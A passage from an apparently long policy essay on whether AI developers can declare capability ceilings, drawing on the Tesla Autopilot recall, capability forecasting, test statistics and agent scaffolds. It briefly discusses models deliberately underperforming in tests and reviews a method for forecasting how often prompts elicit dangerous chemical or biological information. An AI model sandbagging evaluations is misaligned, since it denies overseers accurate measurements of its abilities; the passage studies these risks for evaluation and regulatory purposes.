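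NHTSA had to decide this for Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or crossing traffic, unless it was running with a separate city-streets feature. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, but they could also switch Autopilot on outside those highways.

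NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes. According to its *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), it set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, often by nudging the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on.

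According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data to measure how long the driver had to react. The frontal crashes killed 14 people. One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023 near Warrenton, Virginia, where a Tesla on a rural highway hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path. That road had cross traffic, so it was outside the domain Tesla had declared. NHTSA's tables sort crashes by what happened, not by type of road, so they don't show how many other crashes were outside that domain.

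NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other companies tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". Drivers who crashed had often satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

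In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autosteer it had built for the US market. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis, but accepted in its report that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent the remedy as a software update, so no owner had to visit a garage.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla made the warnings more prominent on some models, checked drivers' attention more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended drivers for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. It added an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With that option on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off cruise control, and the car would slow down noticeably. To address the use of Autopilot off the highway, Tesla made the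 attention checks stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls. The listed remedy did not stop drivers from starting Autopilot off the highway.

Stopping them would have been technically possible, since General Motors restricts its Super Cruise system to roads it has mapped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, had already asked for better oversight of systems that can operate outside their design domain.

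In April 2024, months after the recall, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate, including for "usage in environments the system is not designed for" (*RQ24009 Open Resume*, 2024). The agency had identified 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three of the earlier types. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update was useless, since there might have been more without it. The agency's other findings were more damaging. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they could find no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. On cars already sold, the single-pull option was off by default, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

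Phil Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions and in August 2024 extended the deadline for part of the reply, but it doesn't appear to have announced whether it considers the remedy adequate. Almost all the cars, 2,007,492 of them, had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

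In January 2026 Tesla ended Autopilot in the US, apparently in part because of its name. A California judge had ruled in December 2025 that calling the system "Autopilot" misled consumers and broke state law, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The state then gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the term. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports that new cars no longer came with Autosteer. A ruling about marketing may therefore have done more to remove the feature from new cars than a safety recall had.

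### How far the Tesla recall is a precedent

The Tesla recall supports the idea that a company can be responsible when its product doesn't stay within the limits the company declared. Tesla's instructions were clear, but NHTSA still treated drivers' misuse as foreseeable and required better controls. Similarly, if a developer declares that its model's classifiers block requests for ransomware but ordinary users can easily get around them, an AI regulator could treat the weak classifiers as the defect, even though the terms of service forbid ransomware.

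The Autopilot case is a much weaker precedent for recalling a model that is more capable than its developer declared. Autopilot's domain was the set of conditions its designers had prepared it for, and part of the danger was that drivers trusted it to do more than it could. NHTSA described this as a gap between drivers' expectations and the system's "true capabilities". If Tesla had discovered that Autopilot drove flawlessly on country roads, it would probably have advertised that ability, and NHTSA would have had no crashes to investigate. With a model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, the danger comes from the extra capability itself.

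NHTSA also acted only after many crashes, and the recall came 28 months after it opened its investigation. Under the AI scheme, demonstrating that a model exceeds its declared capabilities could justify action before anyone was hurt, so a regulator would have to estimate the harm a capability might cause instead of counting crashes.

A newer NHTSA investigation concerns whether Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system that still requires supervision, can recognise when conditions have become unsuitable. It covers more than three million cars. After nine incidents, one of them fatal, the agency is concerned about how the software detects poor visibility and warns the driver (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to the stage that usually comes before a recall (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving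 Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

A car can use cameras to detect fog and a map to tell whether it's on a motorway, but a language model usually can't check whether someone who asks for help with a security test has the network owner's permission.

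## Whether a capability limit can be known before release

A developer can estimate a model's limits by extrapolating from earlier or smaller models, or by testing the finished one. Extrapolation predicts average scores fairly well, but it is too imprecise to support a claim that the model will score at most 5% on one kind of task. Tests can support such a claim if the testers try about as hard as the people who will later use the model.

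### Forecasting from earlier models

Before training a large language model, developers can predict its average error in guessing the next word of a text. The error falls smoothly as they add data and parameters, so they can train several small models, fit a curve to their errors and extend it to the larger model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) traces this work back to 2017. Average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are also fairly predictable.

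Individual abilities are harder to predict than overall performance. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by David Owen in which the computing power used in training predicted models' combined score on a large collection of tasks but not their scores on individual tasks. Errors partly cancel out in an average, so a forecast that is too high for chess and too low for Farsi may still get the combined score right.

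Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it will complete the task 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many apparent jumps depend on how researchers score the task, and disappear under a smoother measure. But an attacker needs the whole attack to work, so a declaration about hacking has to use the success rate for whole attacks, even though that rate can jump suddenly.

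Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast how well leading models would perform as agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. They tested six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The method they chose uses a release date to predict the leading model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and then uses that rating to predict a benchmark score. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Another method had an error of 8.2 points but needed benchmark results that many leading models lacked. Some test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast made a year ahead would be.

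A February 2025 paper forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. This 33-point gap is much larger than the forecasting method's typical error. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the paper forecast that models would match experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

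Forecasts like these are useful for planning but too imprecise for setting a capability ceiling. If the forecast success rate on a family of hacking tasks is 4% and the typical error is nine or ten points, the true rate could easily be 12%.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system for predicting whether a model will answer an individual question correctly. ADeLe rates how much each question demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5+, on 18 scales such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other people's minds. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail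 a question rated 4 on that scale, even if its ability in natural science is high.

They then trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings which questions each model would answer correctly. The program's score is, in effect, how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

| Questions to predict | Average over 15 models | OpenAI's o1 |
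|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 84% | 85% |
| From new tasks | 81% | 81% |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 71% |

The predictions got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length, such as o1. Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models still succeeded fairly often, and a capability ceiling concerns the tasks that are hard for those models.

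Developers also have to run the finished model on the questions to draw its profile, and few of the questions involve acting over many steps. A profile could still help a developer decide which limits to test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same scales in work on measuring models' tendencies.

### Time horizons and fixed ceilings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

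The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026. Horizons would grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one, so a developer who predicted next year's model from the old trend would underestimate its horizon by a factor of three.

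The commentary predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Outside forecasters therefore can't properly check why the trend changed or whether it will last.

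Even people who follow these measurements closely find them hard to interpret. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that this forecast seemed much too low, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, though based on a different set of tasks, makes the January forecast look fairly accurate.

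The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR (2026) acknowledged the shortage in January, and by May it warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time because each one requires paying skilled people for days of work.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

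METR's trend compares successive models, so it doesn't show that a released model's ceiling rises every 3.6 months. But even one model's ceiling is hard to measure. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks. On the kind of curve METR fits, its success rate would fall to 5% only on tasks that take people about 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. Testers would need dozens of such tasks to check a 5% ceiling directly. They could instead declare a ceiling for a narrower kind of task that the model is unusually bad at.

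Models still have clear weaknesses in work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too. A limit on capability at these tasks would also be hard to enforce, because a developer could dispute the judges' opinion that its model's output was useful.

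### How much a failed test proves

Testers need at least 59 failures in a row to support the sample declaration's 5% ceiling at 95% confidence. Lower ceilings require many more failures, and for small rates the number is about 3 divided by the rate.

| Ceiling | Failures needed in a row | Computing cost at $200 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $11,800 |
| 1% | 299 | $59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $599,000 |
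| One in a million | About 3 million | About $600 million |

The attempts have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. METR ran GPT-5 several times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Testers therefore learn much less about the whole family of tasks from six attempts at each of ten tasks than from one attempt at each of sixty.

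A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would almost certainly fail all 59 attempts in a test. Even a test with a million attempts would miss the ability 37% of the time. But if customers make ten million attempts after release, they can expect about ten successes.

Ten successes in ten million attempts are far below a 5% ceiling, but they matter more if the user can recognise them. An intruder can tell when an attack has worked, and can keep trying for as long as the money lasts. A novice who has ten million recipes for a poison, ten of them correct, still has to identify the correct ones.

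### Extrapolating from a small test to millions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate some rare events with less testing. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working, since a model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

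Researchers begin with a small test of, say, 1,000 prompts that ask for the same dangerous information in different ways. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with that information. They can often do this without generating any answers. A language model calculates a probability for every word it might write next, so multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in a particular harmful sentence gives the chance that the model will write it.

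The researchers then keep only the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, because ordinary prompts reveal little about the most dangerous one in a large deployment. They convert each probability *p* into a score, *s* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that high scores should roughly follow a straight line:

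> log(share of prompts that score above *s*) = *a* × *s* + *b*

They find the *a* and *b* that best fit the ten prompts and extend the line. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest-scoring prompt represents the top 0.1%. The extended line gives an estimate of the score that only 0.001% of prompts would exceed, which is about what the highest-scoring of 100,000 prompts would reach.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and the best in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If the line holds, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

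| Number of prompts | Chance that the best one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

Even if the model refuses all 1,000 test prompts, the developer could still learn that a million prompts would probably include one that gets the model to comply once in every 18 tries.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They treated small samples of these prompts as the test and larger ones as the deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test and deployment sizes. They underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, while a simpler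 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that signalled useful content. Their predictions were correct in 75% of cases when they forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

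The method is promising for declarations about blocked behaviours, where the developer already knows which answers it wants to prevent. But the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real models answer billions of requests a day. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The researchers leave that problem to later work.

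The method would be much harder to use for a ceiling on hacking. A model breaking into a network may take hundreds of actions that depend on how the network responds, so testers can't calculate its chance of success from one sentence. They have to run actual attempts, which cost up to $200 each.

### The assumptions behind a test

Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that tests reveal little about a model's safety unless several assumptions hold. For finished models, the main assumptions are that testers have thought of the relevant threats, chosen tasks that represent those threats well, and elicited the model's full ability. They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts.

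Threat coverage is the easiest assumption to overlook, because a test can't reveal a danger nobody thought to test for. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might justify this assumption for misuse by people, if experts can list the ways a criminal would use the model. They are more doubtful about a model acting by itself, which might find an opportunity that no human had noticed. ADeLe helps a little because its general scales apply to tasks nobody has listed, but it covers little of the long, interactive work an autonomous model would do. A ceiling on a named family of tasks avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover dangers outside that family.

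Testers usually can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would need to be able to do that task to cause the real harm. If the model could cause the harm another way, failing the task is little evidence that it can't.

Later evidence is mixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If models do worse on messy real work than on tidy benchmarks, a model that fails the benchmark version of a task will probably fail the real one too. But these figures are for ordinary research work, and an attacker can look for the one target where the model does well. GPT-5 always solved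 some tasks and never solved others of similar length, which supports Barnett and Thiergart's worry, since failure on one task doesn't imply failure on the next. Zhou and colleagues add that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. For example, one civil-service exam is supposed to test logic but also requires much other knowledge and skill.

Later work has most weakened the assumption that testers can elicit a model's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might justify this assumption for misuse by giving testers advantages over the public, such as versions without safety training and permission to train the model further. For autonomous models, testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and nobody knew how to show that they had. The scaffold makes a large difference even in ordinary tests. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-Bench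 Verified from a model that scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". It points out that users can improve a model's results with more computing, better scaffolds or assets that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. It recommends asking what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. That question is easier to answer, and it fits a declaration that names tools and a budget. Goemans and colleagues still doubt that developers can anticipate everything users will get a model to do.

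Models may also deliberately underperform in tests. METR checked GPT-5 for this by having an AI review the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for the same evaluation, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Barnett and Thiergart proposed something similar, but they also want development to stop if experts find the justifications inadequate.

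That penalty is severe, because the paper concludes that developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for autonomous models. If regulators had applied it strictly in 2024, they would probably have halted work on the most advanced models. Someone who thinks that is too harsh can still accept the disclosure requirement. If an outsider later gets the model to exceed its declared limit, the published assumptions would help a regulator determine whether the testers chose the wrong tasks, used poor tools or were unlucky.

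Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them before the dangerous ability emerges. Faster progress makes this assumption harder to defend. Another is that forecasters can track everything that improves models, including changes in data and algorithms. Anthropic's redactions show why outsiders will struggle to do this.

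### Arguing from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the case rests on the inability argument, which is that the model can't cause the harm in question, the developer doesn't have to show that the model will refuse harmful requests or that its classifiers will stop misuse.

For example, a developer might claim that criminals with $10,000 couldn't use its model to break into a well-defended network. The developer would first list the ways into such a network and identify a step that they all require, such as gaining control of an administrator's account. Testers would then give a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests the same tools and money that the criminals would have, and have it attempt that step many times. If it succeeds less than 5% of the time, it must complete the whole break-in less than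 5% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. Testing one step also costs less than staging whole attacks.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart describe. The test doesn't cover any way in that doesn't need the administrator's account, such as persuading an employee to copy the files. If the criminals have a better scaffold than the testers, the 5% is too low. The criminals may also complete the difficult step themselves and use the model for the rest, so the developer has to consider what a person and the model can do together.

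Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A developer of one of those models can't argue that it is safe because it codes badly, and will have to rely on safeguards or show that the model still fails at some other step needed to cause harm.

### Declarations that developers can support today

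Developers can support a claim that a model will complete at most a few percent of a named family of tasks, with fixed tools and a fixed budget, if a computer can check the results and there are enough unseen tasks. They can also declare a limit on how often a model will give ordinary users a particular kind of harmful answer. In Jones and colleagues' tests with 900 prompts, a limit set at ten times the forecast would have held at least 86% of the time. Such a limit wouldn't cover attackers who adapt, or deployments far larger than those the researchers simulated.

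No available test can show that a model "cannot" do something regardless of the tools and effort used. Developers also cannot show that an agent succeeds less than once in a million attempts at an expensive task, or that an autonomous model has no dangerous abilities they failed to consider. A precise ceiling written before training would be largely guesswork. A 5% ceiling on a strong model's general software work would also be largely guesswork until somebody builds enough test tasks that take people months to complete.

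Within these limits, a developer still has to choose how much margin to leave. If a model fails all 299 tasks in a test, its developer could declare a ceiling of 1% on its success rate. That would be more informative to a regulator than a higher ceiling, but the model might exceed it as soon as somebody builds a slightly better scaffold. If the developer declared 5% instead, outsiders could raise the success rate to nearly five times the highest rate consistent with the test before the model exceeded the ceiling.

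## How agent frameworks raise what a released model can do

The right margin depends on how much more customers can get out of a model than its testers did. Even customers who can't retrain the model can put it in a better scaffold. In published comparisons, changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by between almost nothing and about 44 percentage points.

### What a scaffold adds

A language model produces only text. It can write a command that opens a file, but other software has to run the command. In ReAct, the simplest common scaffold, a program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer.

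Better tools let the model do more with each step. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to find certain products in an online shop. It fetched the first 100 products, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. One remedy is to let the model write a short program that calls the tools. The program can search the whole catalogue and return only the matches, which leaves less text for the model to keep track of. On tasks with a lot of material to read, letting GPT-5.2 write such programs raised its success rate from 39% to 49%.

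A scaffold can also make the model write a plan before it starts. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, found that this raised two open-weight models' success rates at fixing the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by about two percentage points. Plans from a stronger model could bring much larger gains, but some of the ability then comes from that model.

Other additions catch mistakes that have little to do with ability. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents fixing bugs often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. One extra check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure by the model Kimi K3 on a task about a payments system. In OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold, Kimi finished its design but sent the same faulty editing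 command four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

Some scaffolds split the work among several copies of a model, called subagents. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built a scaffold one part at a time and tested it on 200 tasks that involve writing a whole program. Purpose-built file tools and subagents with specific jobs, such as testing the program, helped most reliably. General-purpose subagents sometimes made results worse, and so did compressing the conversation to save space. With all the parts combined, two models scored 7.4 and 6.2 points higher than they did with a minimal scaffold.

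### Repeated attempts

A scaffold can also run the model many times and submit the best result. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that it fails fifty independent attempts in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of solving the task at least once.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a success. The first assumption fails if the 2% is an average over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty:

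| How the model reaches an average of 2% | Tasks it solves at least once in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| It solves every task 2% of the time | 64% |
| It solves a fifth of the tasks 10% of the time and never solves the rest | 20% |
| It always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest | 2% |

Real models probably fall between the extremes, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

The second assumption holds when answers can be checked. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, and a programmer can run tests. Without a check, picking one of the fifty answers at random still gives a 2% chance of success. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a scaffold that submits the first answer to pass succeeds only about 26% of the time, because wrong answers are so much more common. Models can be poor checkers of their own work. Li and colleagues found that many failures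 came at the end, when an agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished.

### How much the choice of scaffold matters

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that test general assistants on web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models had three attempts at each of 53 questions from level 1, the easiest, and 86 from level 2. The first scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model took turns as a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that could send the work back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then carried it out in a fresh conversation.

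The level 2 success rates below exclude runs that ended because of an error in Anthropic's web-fetching service. The last column counts those runs as failures. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst scaffolds, calculated before rounding.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Gap | Gap with errors as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 20 points |
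| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 6 points |

Error recovery may explain part of the difference. ReAct made about 22 tool calls per level 2 attempt, compared with nine and six in the other scaffolds. But when a tool call went wrong, ReAct reached the right answer only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the scaffold with the rater and 51% for the one with the advance plan.

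Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At level 1 this was true of the Claude models, whose gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, so Starace rejected the prediction.

The rejection is less certain than it looks because ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and the level 2 gap between them was 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. These Claude results fit the original prediction, but Gemini's gap of 11 points does not.

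The results are more uncertain because 348 of the 6,255 planned runs didn't finish. All of these used Claude models, and nearly all used the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode. A model that already plans and checks its work while reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that makes it do the same.

The difference in tools matters less when setting a capability ceiling, because users can change the tools as well as the rest of the scaffold. A tester who used only the ReAct setup would have underestimated Opus by 14 to 28 points.

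Testing with a single scaffold can also miss tasks that the model can solve with another. Hao and colleagues compared five open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The best one solved 147. The five solved 184 between them, but only 52 were solved by all five. Someone who tried all five and could recognise a working fix would succeed on 61% of the bugs, instead of 49% with the best scaffold alone. Some of that gain probably comes from having five attempts, but how much is unclear because the comparison doesn't include five attempts with the best scaffold.

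The gap was larger still for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, where Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold scored 33% and the best public one scored 62.2%. The range has narrowed since that model's release in 2024. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results between 73.2% and 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three scaffolds. Hu and colleagues likewise found that complex scaffolds helped strong models less than weak ones at fixing bugs, though the stronger models could make better use of them on more open-ended work, such as writing whole programs.

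A model that already fixes three-quarters of the bugs has little room to improve. A capability ceiling concerns tasks that the model mostly fails, so the narrow range for Opus is weak evidence that a better scaffold wouldn't help with those tasks.

Users also no longer have to design scaffolds by hand. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study how a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, succeeded and failed on about 20 tasks of each kind, and then rewrite its scaffold. GPT-5-mini then averaged 66% over thirteen sets of tasks, compared with about 60% in scaffolds that people had designed. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the scaffold itself, it failed to beat the human designs in most areas. A developer's next model could therefore make its previous one more capable.

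### Scaffolds that lower scores or change little

A more elaborate scaffold can make a model perform worse. Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 tasks such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a pile of emails. It completed 34% of them in a simple ReAct loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's own Claude Agent software. In the latter, Claude often launched many subagents without the tools they needed, then had to start again after using up much of its working space. It eventually made up some of the details. The difference is five or six tasks out of 75, so it could be due to chance.

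With Anthropic's version of the tool-calling programs described above, the same model completed 49.3%. A scaffold that lowers the score doesn't limit what users can get from the model, because a user who wants results will switch to one that works. The 49.3% is therefore the figure that matters for the declaration. A tester who had used only the Claude Agent software would have reported about half that.

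Good scaffolds often perform about equally well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's default scaffolds. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three scaffolds gave similar overall results on 36 AI research tasks and ranked three models in the same order. The scaffolds differed mainly in how much their results varied from run to run.

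*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also found small average effects, but on safety rather than capability. It ran six models through 60,112 tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, either directly or in one of three scaffolds. ReAct and a scaffold with several agents each lowered safety scores by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered scores by 7.3 points, partly because most of the parts no longer included the multiple-choice answer options.

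These averages conceal large differences between models. On the flattery test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for compliance with banking rules. Across five scaffolds, average compliance for four models ranged from 87% to 92%, but one model's compliance ranged from 82% to 94%. A developer's declaration covers one model, so an average over several is a poor guide to how wrong the declaration could be.

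Gringras's results matter for declarations that a model blocks certain behaviours, because a block may work in a chat window but fail in an agent. They provide little evidence about capability ceilings, because answering a question about bias doesn't require the tools or long sequences of steps that scaffolds are meant to help with.

### Models trained inside their developers' software

Developers can now train models inside the scaffolds they sell. If a model trained this way gains little from other scaffolds, the developer could test it in the scaffold it was trained in and assume that outsiders won't get much more out of it.

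Li and colleagues tested this assumption's practical side in October 2026, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two models scored as follows:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49% | 56% |
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
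| PI | 30% | 60% |

The best outside scaffold beat the developer's own software by only eight points for Claude and five for GPT-6 Astra. On two other sets of tasks, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude, and Codex came within three points of the best for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that tested only in its own software would therefore have come fairly close to the model's best score, while an outsider who tested Claude only in PI would have missed nearly half of what it could do.

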